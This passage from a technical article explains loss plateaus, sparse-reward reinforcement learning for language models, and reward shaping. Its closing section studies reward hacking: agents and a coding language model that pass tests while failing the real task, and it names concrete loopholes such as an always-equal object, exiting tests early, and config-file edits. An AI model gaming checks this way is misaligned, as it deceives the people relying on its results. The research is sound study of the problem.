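The two-weight plateau is short because the wait grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. In deeper networks it can be far longer. Suppose r weights in a row all start at ε. The slope for each weight contains the product of the other r − 1, so near the start

dw/dt ≈ wʳ⁻¹

With two small weights, this gives exponential growth. With three or more, growth is much slower at first, and the wait is about 1/((r − 2)εʳ⁻²). The table gives the time each weight needs to reach 0.5, ignoring the slowdown as the output approaches its target.

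| Number of small layers | Time from ε = 0.01 | Time from ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 98 | 998 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| 6 | 25 million | 250 billion |

Rawal and DeWeese (2026) proved in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* that the same scaling holds for networks with smooth nonlinear neurons and many weights per layer. The scaling depends on how many layers start with small weights. Layers with weights of ordinary size and the number of neurons per layer change the wait only by a constant factor. Standard ways of choosing the starting weights avoid the extreme waits in the table because they keep a signal from shrinking much as it passes through each layer.

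The wait also depends on the data. Before training, a developer can multiply each input by its correct output and average the results over the training set, which gives a vector. Other things being equal, the wait is inversely proportional to the length of this vector. Rawal and DeWeese tested this prediction on pictures of handwritten digits and everyday objects. The theory leaves a constant factor open, so they fixed it from a single condition for each number of small layers and predicted the waits in the other conditions. The predictions were close, and they remained so when training used finite steps and random batches.

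In Rawal and DeWeese's theory, networks also don't always learn one feature at a time. If a network has a single output, all the features that contribute to the average grow together in fixed proportions as the network escapes the first saddle point. Stages in linear networks come from having several outputs, which can give the data several independent directions of different strength. The proof stops after this first escape, and Rawal and DeWeese leave open whether the remaining nonlinear parts of the target cause further delays.

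### Grokking

In grokking, a network soon answers all the training examples correctly but does badly on new ones. Its accuracy on new examples plateaus for a long time, then rises quickly to nearly perfect without any new training data.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what changes inside such a network. They trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network behind chatbots, to add two numbers modulo 113, giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The network trained on 30% of the 113² = 12,769 possible questions, about 3,830, and was tested on the rest. Training included weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step.

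The network had memorised the training questions by about step 1,400. The loss on the test questions stayed high until about step 9,400, then fell sharply over the next 4,600 steps. The finished network represented each number as an angle, like the position of a hand on a clock with 113 hours, and added numbers by adding their angles. It used five such clocks, running at different speeds.

Knowing this, Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network had relied on the clocks at each stage of training. When they removed the five clock signals from its outputs, its loss on the training questions rose steadily between steps 1,400 and 9,400, so the network was relying more and more on the clocks, even for questions it had already memorised. When they kept only the clock signals, the loss began to fall well before the ordinary test loss did. The sum of the squared weights also fell throughout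 the flat stretch. Test performance improved late because the memorised solution interfered with answers to new questions until weight decay removed it.

During the flat stretch, the network was still improving on a slightly different score, the training loss plus a penalty on large weights. Weight decay acts like such a penalty, and the clocks fit the training data with smaller weights than memorising does, so the network could keep improving after its training accuracy had reached 100%. Grokking also doesn't have to begin near a saddle point of the training loss. According to Corlouer and colleagues, some researchers think it marks a change from lazy training, in which a network fits the data while its weights stay close to their starting values, to training that produces new features.

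The measurements cover one small network on one arithmetic problem. The two most informative ones required knowing the finished solution, so someone watching the run at step 5,000 would not have known which signals to remove.

### Evolving populations pause too

Biologists have long debated why many species in the fossil record change little for millions of years and then abruptly give way to new ones. In *Evolution in the weak-mutation limit* (2021), Bakhtin, Katsnelson and colleagues showed that a simple model of mutation and selection produces pauses and bursts without any change in the environment. Their model has a large population of fixed size in which beneficial mutations are very rare.

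Most of the time, nearly all individuals belong to one type. Bakhtin and colleagues describe this state as a saddle point because a fitter type would spread and a less fit one would die out. If k beneficial mutations are available and each occurs at a rate of λ per individual, the average wait for one is

1/(kλN)

If the new type has a fitness advantage of s, its share of the population, x, then follows

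dx/dt = s x(1 − x)

This is the same logistic curve as in the two-weight network. Spreading through the population takes a time of about ln(N)/s.

Suppose a population of 100,000 has one beneficial mutation available, which gives a 1% advantage. It occurs in one in a billion individuals per generation, so it appears once every 10,000 generations on average. About 99 in 100 such mutations die out early by chance, so the population waits about a million generations for one that survives. That one spreads to half the population in roughly 1,150 generations. For the first half of that time, fewer than one individual in 200 carries it, and average fitness hardly rises.

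The spread of the mutation resembles the hidden growth in the two-weight network, but the much longer wait before the spread does not. The model treats all individuals of a type as interchangeable, so nothing builds up during the wait. After 900,000 generations without success, the expected wait is still a million more generations. A network near a saddle point, by contrast, gets closer to leaving with every step.

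The pauses also tend to lengthen as a population nears a peak. If ten independent improvements remain, any of them can come next, so the wait for the first is a tenth as long as the wait for the last. At the peak, no beneficial mutation is available, and the time needed to leave grows exponentially with population size. Bakhtin and colleagues expect such peaks to be rare compared with saddle points, but their model does not measure how often real populations reach one.

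Such pauses are consistent with Dawkins's account of small steps. Each burst in the model consists of a mutation that improves on the previous type, and a longer wait for an improvement does not make it larger.

### Plateaus that do not end

Some plateaus last forever because of an exact symmetry. In the two-weight network, if a starts at 0.01 and b at −0.01, both weights shrink towards zero and the loss never drops below ½. Maleknia and Sato describe the same problem in two neurons that start with identical weights. The neurons receive identical updates, so they stay identical, and the network can learn only what a smaller network could. Random starting weights avoid this because an exact match is practically impossible. In the two-weight example, raising b's starting value by one millionth lets the network escape after about 14 units of time.

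A plateau can also contain local minima, as on the flat sets created by copying a neuron. According to *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, this can happen only if the original, smaller network was at a local minimum. A run that settles in one of these minima has stalled, even though moving along the flat set, without raising the loss, could bring it to a point from which the loss can decrease.

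In other cases a way down exists but takes too long to follow in practice. Six small layers with weights of 0.01 would need about 2.5 billion steps to leave the plateau at a learning rate of 0.01. Halfway through that time, each weight has grown by only 19%, whereas each weight in the two-weight network has grown tenfold halfway through its own plateau. Even after 99% of the time, the six-layer network's weights are only about three times their original size.

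The data may also give training nothing to start from. Suppose a network has two inputs, each 1 or −1, and must output their product. If all four combinations are equally common, the average of input times output is zero, and Rawal and DeWeese's theory no longer predicts when the network will escape the plateau. The two-input problem is still easy to solve in other ways. But if the target is the product of 30 such inputs, no group of 29 gives any information about the answer, so a partial solution reduces the loss by almost nothing. Minsky's mesas were of this type, and a similar problem occurs in reinforcement learning when every attempt gets zero reward.

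### How to tell during a run

The size of the slope is often more informative than the loss. In the two-weight network, the slope rises from 0.014 to 0.104 in the first two units of time, while the loss falls by 1%. The rise is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so an observer can estimate when the plateau will end. At time 2, each weight is 0.074 and is growing by a factor of 2.7 per unit of time. At that rate, each would reach 0.71, where the product of the two weights is one half, at about time 4.3. They actually reach it at time 4.6 because growth slows near the end.

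A falling slope is harder to interpret, because the slope shrinks near a saddle point as well as near a minimum. Clear downward curvature would show that there is a way down. But finding none does not establish a minimum, because with three or more small layers, the surface at the origin has no curvature in the direction of escape. Rawal and DeWeese warn that checking curvature can miss such saddle points.

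A further test is to copy the network, change the copy's weights slightly, and continue training both.

| Situation | Size of the slope | Most downward curvature | Effect of changing the weights slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving an ordinary saddle point | Grows exponentially | Clearly negative | Escape comes a little sooner or later |
| Approaching a saddle point | Shrinks | Negative near the saddle point | The network still escapes later |
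| Identical neurons at a saddle point | Shrinks to zero | Negative | The neurons separate and training resumes |
| Several very small layers | Grows extremely slowly | Close to zero | Enlarging the small weights greatly shortens the wait |
| Local minimum with upward curvature all round | Shrinks to zero | None | The loss returns to the same level |

Enlarging the small weights is the most revealing test for a network with many small layers. Doubling them cuts the wait to a sixteenth in the six-layer example, but shortens it by only about 0.7 units of time in the two-weight network. A developer could also train short runs from larger starting weights and use Rawal and DeWeese's formula to estimate how long the original run would take.

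In practice, measuring the slope takes a large fixed sample of data, because the variation between small batches can hide it. Corlouer and colleagues found that in deep linear networks, the noise this variation adds to the updates along a feature peaks before the network has fully learned that feature. Noise that grows during a flat stretch could therefore be an early sign of a drop in the loss. But measuring the noise along a particular feature requires knowing which feature to look for.

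Grokking is harder to predict, because the slope of the training loss does not show whether the network is learning a solution that works on new examples. If the weights shrink while training accuracy stays constant, the network is still changing, but weight decay can also shrink the weights of a network that never generalises. A better test would be to look for the intended solution directly, as Nanda and colleagues did, but with measures chosen before the run. If these measures rose during the flat stretch in runs that later generalised, but not in other runs, an observer could use them to decide which runs to continue.

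## When reinforcement learning has no slope to follow

If a language model fails every attempt at a problem, all its rewards are zero, so reinforcement learning has no basis for favoring a promising attempt over a hopeless one. The average reward may still have a slope, because the model gives almost every possible answer some small probability. But training estimates the slope from a limited number of attempts, and when success is rare enough, the estimate is nearly always zero.

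### Scoring answers against one another

Policy gradient methods sample answers from the model and make the better ones more likely. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, give the rule in this form:

slope of the average reward ∝ average of A(y) ∇ log π(y)

Here π(y) is the probability that the model produces answer y, and ∇ log π(y) is the direction to move the weights to make y more likely. The advantage, A(y), is the reward for y minus the model's average reward on the same question.

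Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used version, estimates that average by having the model answer each question several times. If a group has G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the group has eight answers. If one is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.38. If four are correct, the advantages are 1 and −1. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the rewards do not change the weights. Developers often add a term that holds the model close to an earlier version of itself, and Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, point out that only this term still moves the weights in such a group.

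If each answer is correct with probability p, the chance that a group carries no signal is

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

| Success rate | Groups of 8 with a signal | Groups of 64 with a signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.6% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 99% | nearly 100% |

Questions that the model almost always gets right lose their signal too, but there is little left to learn from them. Hard questions are a bigger problem, and they are common. Agrawal and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, earned no reward on 46% of the questions in MATH, a collection of competition problems, and 83% of those in the harder DAPO-MATH. After one round of GRPO training, the shares were still 40% and 78%.

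*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of this kind of training, describes how a developer can discard the groups without a signal and sample again. At a success rate of 0.001, the model has to write about 1,000 answers to produce one useful group of eight. If it cannot produce a correct answer at all, sampling more does not help.

### Why such a plateau can end abruptly

Even with unlimited samples, progress would be slow at first, because the average reward is nearly flat where success is rare. Suppose a single weight, w, sets the success rate:

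p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ)

The slope of p is then p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is one half but only 0.001 when p is 0.001. If the steps are small, the success rate grows at the rate

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

Going from 0.001 to one half takes about 1,013 units of time. The first 905 units bring the value to 0.01, the next 95 to 0.1, and the last 13 to one half. On a chart, this looks like a long failure followed by a breakthrough, although the weight moves in the same direction throughout.

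A starting success rate ten times lower makes the wait about ten times longer. The two-weight network was much less sensitive to its starting point, since starting 10,000 times closer to the saddle point only tripled its wait. In groups of eight, GRPO's division by σ makes the average step about 2.6 times as long when success is rare, which shortens the plateau without changing its shape.

### Accurate rewards that barely differ

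A reward can be nearly flat even if every answer earns a different score. A reward model is a network that scores answers in place of human judges, and developers usually rate it by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks in the right order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that the speed of the language model's training also depends on the reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers sampled from the language model.

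Suppose a language model gives a mediocre answer half the time, a good answer almost half the time, and an excellent answer once in a million attempts. One reward model scores these answers 0.50, 0.51 and 1. It ranks every pair correctly, but the reward variance is only about 0.000025 because the two common answers have almost the same score. A second reward model scores them 0, 1 and 0.9. It wrongly ranks the good answer above the excellent one, but the reward variance is 0.25. Plain policy gradient would at first shift probability from the mediocre answer to the good one about 100 times faster with the second reward model, even though it is less accurate.

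Razin and colleagues proved that the time the average reward needs to rise by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

1 / (average reward variance at the start)^(1/3)

This holds for both the score used in training and the true reward. Low variance makes the slope small and limits how quickly it can grow, so it stays small for some time. A second theorem states that, for any starting model, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it fast. A third states that which of two reward models is better can depend on the language model being trained. The second and third theorems assume a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each answer, and all three assume the slope is computed exactly.

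To test this, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models. A high-quality reward model served as the true reward. They trained five others to predict its preferences, using different mixtures of Pythia's own answers and answers from other models. They also made a version of the true reward that kept every ranking but shrank the differences between scores. They put all the scores on a common scale, so that multiplying a reward by a constant could not increase its variance.

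| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Learned only from Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66% |
| Learned from an even mixture | 0.555 | 64% |
| Learned only from other models' answers | 0.314 | 59% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward with compressed differences | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the learned rewards even worked better than the true reward. Across the five learned reward models and the compressed one, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on Pythia's answers. An average of variance and overall accuracy had a higher correlation than either alone, at 0.94.

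The advantage of the inaccurate rewards was temporary. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under them and sometimes fell because of reward hacking. These runs also used a method that does not divide by the spread of rewards within each group. GRPO does, so it would remove the difference in speed between the two reward models in the three-answer example. However, Razin and colleagues report that the theory's implications also hold for GRPO in practice.

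### From near-zero reward to near-perfect scores

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on problems it had never solved. To make sure it could not have seen the solutions, they adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a small programming language for the factories and generated new puzzles. In the HAS family of puzzles, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence of colours, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with four billion weights, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

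GRPO made no progress when the reward was 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the share of tests a program passed. This got training started, but the score levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test.

They succeeded by training first with partial credit, then switching to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose sharply, eventually to nearly 100%. Sun and colleagues call this grokking, although in ordinary grokking the network already does well on its training examples during the plateau.

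The warm-up did not need to produce many solutions. Each training step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts at each, or 768 programs. At a success rate of one in 10,000, a correct program turns up about once every 13 steps, which GRPO can then make more likely. Sun and colleagues describe the plateau as exploration that ends when the model discovers the key strategy. The success rate may instead have been growing all along but been too low to see on the chart, as in the one-weight example, where 1/p falls in an almost straight line until shortly before the jump. The 450 steps produced about 350,000 programs, which should be enough to tell gradual growth from a sudden discovery.

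Sun and colleagues also tried to shorten the plateau. Feeding earlier successes back into training made the jump come earlier, but the model then took longer to master the puzzles. Showing the model which tests it had failed also helped, but made training less stable. On a harder family of puzzles, called PREPEND, no program ever passed all the tests, even with partial credit. The share of tests passed rose modestly and then levelled off.

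### How easier problems prepare harder ones

Developers rarely train on hard problems alone. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, explain how a mixture of easy and hard problems can create a slope where the hard ones have none. They study chains of L steps in which the model earns a reward only if the final result is right. The model can already do each step but has to learn which instruction to apply next. If q is roughly the chance of getting a step right, a chain succeeds about qᴸ of the time. The slope that chains of length L contribute is proportional to

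qᴸ(1 − q)

The first factor is tiny when long chains almost always fail, and the second shrinks when there is little left to learn.

| Chance of each step being right | 5 steps | 15 steps | 45 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.00002 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.066 | 0.007 | 0.00001 | almost 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.059 | 0.021 | 0.0009 | almost 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.0095 | 0.0086 | 0.0064 | 0.00007 |
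| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0006 |

At q = 0.5, only the 5-step chains have a useful slope. Training on them raises q to 0.9, where the 15-step chains have a clear slope too. Training on those helps raise q further, until the 45-step chains also have one. Huang and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum because nobody has to schedule the problems in order. If the mixture contains only 5-step and 500-step chains, training on the short ones has to raise q to well above 0.99 by itself, while their slope fades. Success on the long chains stays near zero for most of that time and then rises quickly.

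The table simplifies the theory by assuming that a step is as likely to succeed in a long chain as in a short one. In the full theory, each step is harder in a longer chain, because there are more instructions to mix up. Huang and colleagues prove that beyond a critical length, the slope at the start of training shrinks exponentially with the length of the chain. They also prove that training on worked solutions avoids this flat region, because it corrects each step separately.

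They tested the idea by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on multiplication with GRPO. Trained only on three-digit or four-digit numbers, the model exceeded 90% accuracy within 100 steps. Trained only on five-digit numbers, it got nothing right in 1,000 steps. When they mixed every length from three to nine digits, the model learned the lengths one after another. When they mixed only three, six and nine digits, the model hit a long plateau between lengths, and its accuracy on nine digits stayed at zero.

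Easier problems help only if they call for the same skill. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, asked the same model to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped network to a given end point. With ten branches of ten points each, the model never succeeded. When half the problems had only five branches of five points, it learned to solve the large ones as well. Two other kinds of easy problem failed:

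- With two branches of five points, the model learned to explore two branches and then answer.
- With five branches of two points, it learned to look the answer up in the list of connections, without any searching.

In both cases the average reward stalled at about 0.5, because the model solved the easy half and none of the rest. Sun and colleagues saw something similar in Manufactoria, where puzzles about matching colour patterns prepared the model for HAS, but equally difficult puzzles that treated the colours as binary numbers did not. *POPE* (2026) reports that, in a mixture of easy and hard problems, strategies learned on the easy ones failed to guide learning on the hard ones. Huang and colleagues' theory does not cover such cases, because its easy and hard problems differ only in length.

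### Rewards that lead away from the goal

Unlike a flat reward, a deceptive reward has a slope, but following it leads away from the goal. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) uses the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone tries to pull their fingers out. To escape, they have to push their fingers further in. Following a reward for outward movement would keep them trapped.

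A maze shows the same problem. Suppose a robot starts at (0, 0) and the goal is at (10, 0), in metres. A straight corridor leads towards the goal but ends at a wall at (9, 0). The real route goes up to a corner at (0, 8), across to another at (10, 8), and down to the goal. If the score is closeness to the goal, a robot that hasn't found the real route scores best by stopping at the end of the corridor, 1 metre from the goal. A robot that reaches the first corner is 12.8 metres away, further than when it started. Selection by closeness therefore discards the robots that have started along the real route.

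Novelty search, Lehman and Stanley's alternative, ignores the goal and rewards behaviour unlike anything the search has already produced. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the novelty of a behaviour as its average distance from its K nearest neighbours in an archive of past behaviours. In the maze, a robot's behaviour can be the place where it stops. Suppose K is 3 and the archive holds three stopping places in the corridor, (7, 0), (8, 0) and (9, 0).

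| Where a new robot stops | Distance from the goal | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
| In the corridor, at (8.5, 0) | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| First corner, at (0, 8) | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| Second corner, at (10, 8) | 8 | 8.3 |
| The goal, at (10, 0) | 0 | 2.0 |

Novelty search gives a higher score to a robot that stops at the first corner than to one that stops in the corridor. Once three robots have stopped at that corner, stopping there again scores zero, and the second corner scores higher. The goal has a low novelty score because it is only a metre from the end of the corridor. Novelty search gives no extra credit for reaching the goal, so it may explore much of the maze before a robot happens to stop there.

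In Lehman and Stanley's experiments, evolving neural networks steered simulated robots through mazes with dead ends near the goal. Novelty search reached the goal after testing significantly fewer networks than selecting for closeness to the goal did. On a harder maze, selecting for closeness almost always failed, while novelty search nearly always succeeded. Novelty search also produced two-legged walkers that travelled further than those selected for distance.

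A maze suits novelty search because there are only so many places for a robot to stop. Liu and colleagues note that two solutions can behave in nearly the same way and still differ greatly in quality, so ignoring the goal altogether can be a handicap. One compromise is to maximise

w × (score for the goal) + (1 − w) × (novelty)

If the score for the goal in the maze is minus the distance from it, the choice of w determines which of two stopping points scores higher. With w = 0.5, stopping in the corridor still scores higher than stopping at the first corner, at −0.3 against −0.7. With w = 0.4, the corner scores higher, at 1.7 against −0.1.

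### The price of an added slope

Adding rewards to guide learning towards a goal is called reward shaping. The extra rewards can have peaks and plateaus of their own. In the HAS puzzles, for example, a program that rejects every robot passes all the tests in which rejection is correct. If those are half the tests, it earns half the partial credit without reading the tape, and a small change may lose as many tests as it gains. *What Broke & Why* replaced an all-or-nothing score with one that gave credit for partly correct answers. Training stopped collapsing, but performance levelled off only somewhat higher than before.

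Partial credit may also be unavailable when the model never solves a problem. Two of the methods that Prakash and Buvanesh tested value each step of an answer by finishing the answer several times from that point and checking how often it succeeds. On the large networks no attempt succeeded, so every step had a value of zero. Prakash and Buvanesh then used a stronger model, which solved 65% of these problems, to finish the answers. This gave many steps a nonzero value, but the model in training still solved nothing, and its answers often degenerated into repeated words or characters. They suspect that the two models were too different for the stronger model's success rate to be a useful measure of the other model's steps.

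Training on progressively harder problems avoids the need for an artificial score, but someone has to know which easier problems lead to the hard one. Lehman and Stanley argue that for ambitious goals this may be impossible to work out in advance. The failures with two-branch networks and binary numbers show how easily a sensible guess can be wrong.

A novelty bonus can reward a language model for producing endless new wrong answers, so Hu and colleagues gave the bonus only to correct answers that differed from earlier ones. Over six sets of mathematics problems, this raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B by 4.0 percentage points compared with GRPO. The bonus restores a slope when every answer in a group is correct, but not when every answer is wrong. For questions where every answer was wrong, they had the model continue from one of its own partial answers, choosing one it had written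 with little uncertainty. This second method raised accuracy by 0.9 points on its own, and the two together raised it by 4.9.

A bonus can also distract from the task. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents to find a key and open a door in a small grid world. A computer search chose bonuses for seeing new views, picking up objects, dropping them, and opening or closing doors. These bonuses raised the average success rate over the whole of training from 0.29 to 0.84. Metoyer then added a button that let the agent collect the bonus at once, and the average fell to 0.14, below the 0.29 without bonuses. Agents with the button collected an average of 0.637 out of a maximum bonus of 0.640 per attempt, but mostly failed to open the door.

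Agrawal and colleagues measured the same danger in mathematical reasoning. They used a second network, called a process reward model, to score each step of an answer. One version of training multiplied the step scores together and used the result as the only reward. On questions the model had failed to solve after a round of GRPO, this reward rose rapidly while the share of verified correct answers stayed almost flat. The model had learned to write orderly, step-by-step answers that scored well but were wrong. After training this way on ordinary questions, it averaged 10% accuracy on six sets of test problems, compared with 25% for GRPO.

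The paper's own method, VeriGate, uses the step scores only when every answer in a group is wrong. When a group has both correct and wrong answers, only verified correctness counts. VeriGate raised the average to 28%, although another variant of GRPO reached 27% without step scores. For a model with seven billion weights, the gain over GRPO was less than two percentage points.

On the questions that the model had failed to solve, Agrawal and colleagues also had an independent network score the steps.

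| Measure | Step scores as the only reward | VeriGate |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the network used in training | 0.508 | 0.201 |
| Score from an independent network | 0.033 | 0.142 |
| Verified correctness | 0.017 | 0.016 |

The independent scores suggest that VeriGate improved the reasoning, while the other method mostly taught the model to get high scores from one particular scorer. But with either method, the model solved no more than about 2% of these questions. For HAS, partial credit led to a region where some programs passed every test, and training could then continue on the all-or-nothing reward. The step scores in Agrawal and colleagues' experiment did not lead to such a region.

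## How reward optimisation reaches solutions nobody intended

Training can follow a clear slope to the top of its reward and still end with behaviour that the designer did not want. Because that behaviour really does earn the most reward, training does not get stuck and the score does not reveal the problem. This can happen even without an added bonus like the one that distracted Metoyer's agents. Researchers who evolve programs and machines met the problem long before anyone trained language models with rewards.

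### Falling creatures, a radio and a boat

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects first-hand accounts of unintended solutions. In one of the oldest, from the early 1990s, the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk. He selected the ones that moved fastest along the ground during a short trial. Some lineages evolved tall, rigid bodies that fell over. Falling was fast, and a slightly taller body moved slightly faster as it fell, so selection followed a smooth slope away from walking. Some creatures somersaulted as they fell, which carried them further. Sims solved the problem by letting each body settle on the ground before the timing began.

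In a second case, from 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell were evolving a physical circuit to produce a regular oscillating signal. The evolved circuit had no oscillator of its own and instead picked up radio signals from the oscillators in nearby computers, as Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) recount in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*.

A well-known early case in reinforcement learning dates from 2016, when Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and Clark and Amodei had assumed that a high score would require finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It drove in circles, hitting them repeatedly while it crashed into other boats and caught fire, and scored about 20% more than human players on average.

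Each of these scores matched the designer's intention for the designs the designer had imagined, but the search also tried others and found some that scored well without doing what the designer intended.

### When a reward is hackable

Skalse and colleagues turned this into a definition. Let J(π) be the average total reward that a policy π earns. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

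J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that moving from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and training can raise it by any route without lowering the true reward. The definition ignores how the search works because it is too hard to predict which policies training will visit.

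The paper's main example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room has a value, and the robot's reward is the total value of the rooms it cleans.

| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Hackable? | A pair of choices that shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Attic alone has a higher proxy than bedroom plus kitchen (1 against 0) but a lower true value (1 against 2) |
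| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic plus bedroom has a higher proxy than kitchen alone (2 against 1) but a lower true value (2.5 against 3) |

So a proxy can safely leave out a room, or the differences between rooms, as long as what it leaves out is small enough. But even a small change in the true values, such as raising the kitchen's from 2 to 3, can make a safe proxy unsafe.

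Even the safe cases are safe only if the robot makes the same choice every day. In the first row, cleaning only the kitchen, every day, has a proxy value of 0 and a true value of 1. A robot that acts at random could instead clean only the attic, on half the days, for a proxy value of 0.5 and a true value of 0.5. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy and halves the true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that if policies may randomise in any way, two rewards are always hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. A policy's average reward is a sum of rewards, each multiplied by how often the policy earns it, so it is a linear function of those frequencies. If two such functions slope in different directions, some change in the frequencies raises one and lowers the other.

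The theorem covers language models because they choose their words at random. But it is a weak guide to what training will do. A proxy counts as hackable if switching between any two policies would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward, even if the loss is tiny or training never goes near those policies. Whether a climb takes the wrong direction depends on where it starts and how fast each behaviour grows.

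### A climb that passes the honest solution

Suppose that several types of organism reproduce at different constant rates. A type with growth rate r multiplies by eʳᵗ in time t, so its share of the population is proportional to

(starting share) × e^(r × t)

An idealised policy update follows the same law. It multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(ηr), where r is now the answer's reward and η is the learning rate, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. After n updates, the time is t = ηn.

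Suppose a model gives an honest solution 1% of the time and an exploit 0.1% of the time. The honest solution earns an average reward of 0.9 because it sometimes fails a test, while the exploit earns 1 but is worthless. All other answers earn nothing.

| Time | Honest solution | Exploit | Other answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% | 98.9% | 0.01 |
| 5 | 44% | 7% | 49% | 0.47 |
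| 10 | 78% | 21% | 1% | 0.91 |
| 23 | 50% | 50% | almost 0 | 0.95 |
| 46 | 9% | 91% | almost 0 | 0.99 |

At first both solutions displace the useless answers, and true performance rises with the reward. The honest solution's share grows only while its reward of 0.9 is above average, so it peaks at 78.4% around time 9, when the average reward reaches 0.9, and then falls. The average reward never falls, because its rate of increase equals the variance of the rewards, which cannot be negative. Fisher proved a similar theorem about fitness under natural selection. Someone who watched only the reward would see quick improvement followed by small gains, while true performance fell by almost nine tenths from its peak.

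The time at which the exploit catches up is

ln(honest starting share / exploit starting share) / (difference in reward)

which here is ln(10)/0.1, or 23. If the exploit were ten times rarer at the start, it would catch up 23 units later, at time 46. Rarity therefore buys little protection under this law. Halving the difference in reward doubles the wait, and removing the difference stops the exploit from gaining at all.

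Training can move from the intended solution to the exploit without passing through a region of lower reward. A policy that always gives the intended solution is at a saddle point, because training increases any nonzero probability of the exploit. Wright worried that selection would stop on a peak too early, but here stopping early would be better because the policy would keep the intended solution.

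The exponential law is the fastest plausible version. Under plain policy gradient, the growth of a rare answer also depends on how common it already is, as in the one-weight example, where success grew roughly as p². If 0.1% of answers used the exploit and the rest were honest, the exploit would take 69 units of time to reach half of all answers under the exponential law, and about 5,000 under plain policy gradient with the same learning rate. But a network uses the same weights for every problem, so a trick it finds on one can become more likely on thousands of others.

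Whatever the update, its effect on any behaviour obeys an equation that the geneticist George Price derived for evolution. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived it again for reinforcement learning:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here s measures how strongly an answer shows some trait, T is the average of s over the model's answers, and ω is the answer's new probability divided by its old one. A trait spreads if the answers that show it tend to gain probability, whether or not the reward was meant to favour the trait. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

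### True success that rises and then falls

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, a language model for programming, on coding contest problems. The reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test program with three deliberate loopholes. A solution could return a special object that counts as equal to any correct answer, make the test program exit before it checked anything, or add a configuration file that changes how the tests run. During training, they also measured true success with a complete set of tests that did not affect the reward.

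Proxy success rose to 0.86, while true success peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. By the end, about 65% of the solutions were hacks, which Beigi and colleagues defined as solutions that passed at least 80% of the proxy tests but less than 10% of the complete ones.

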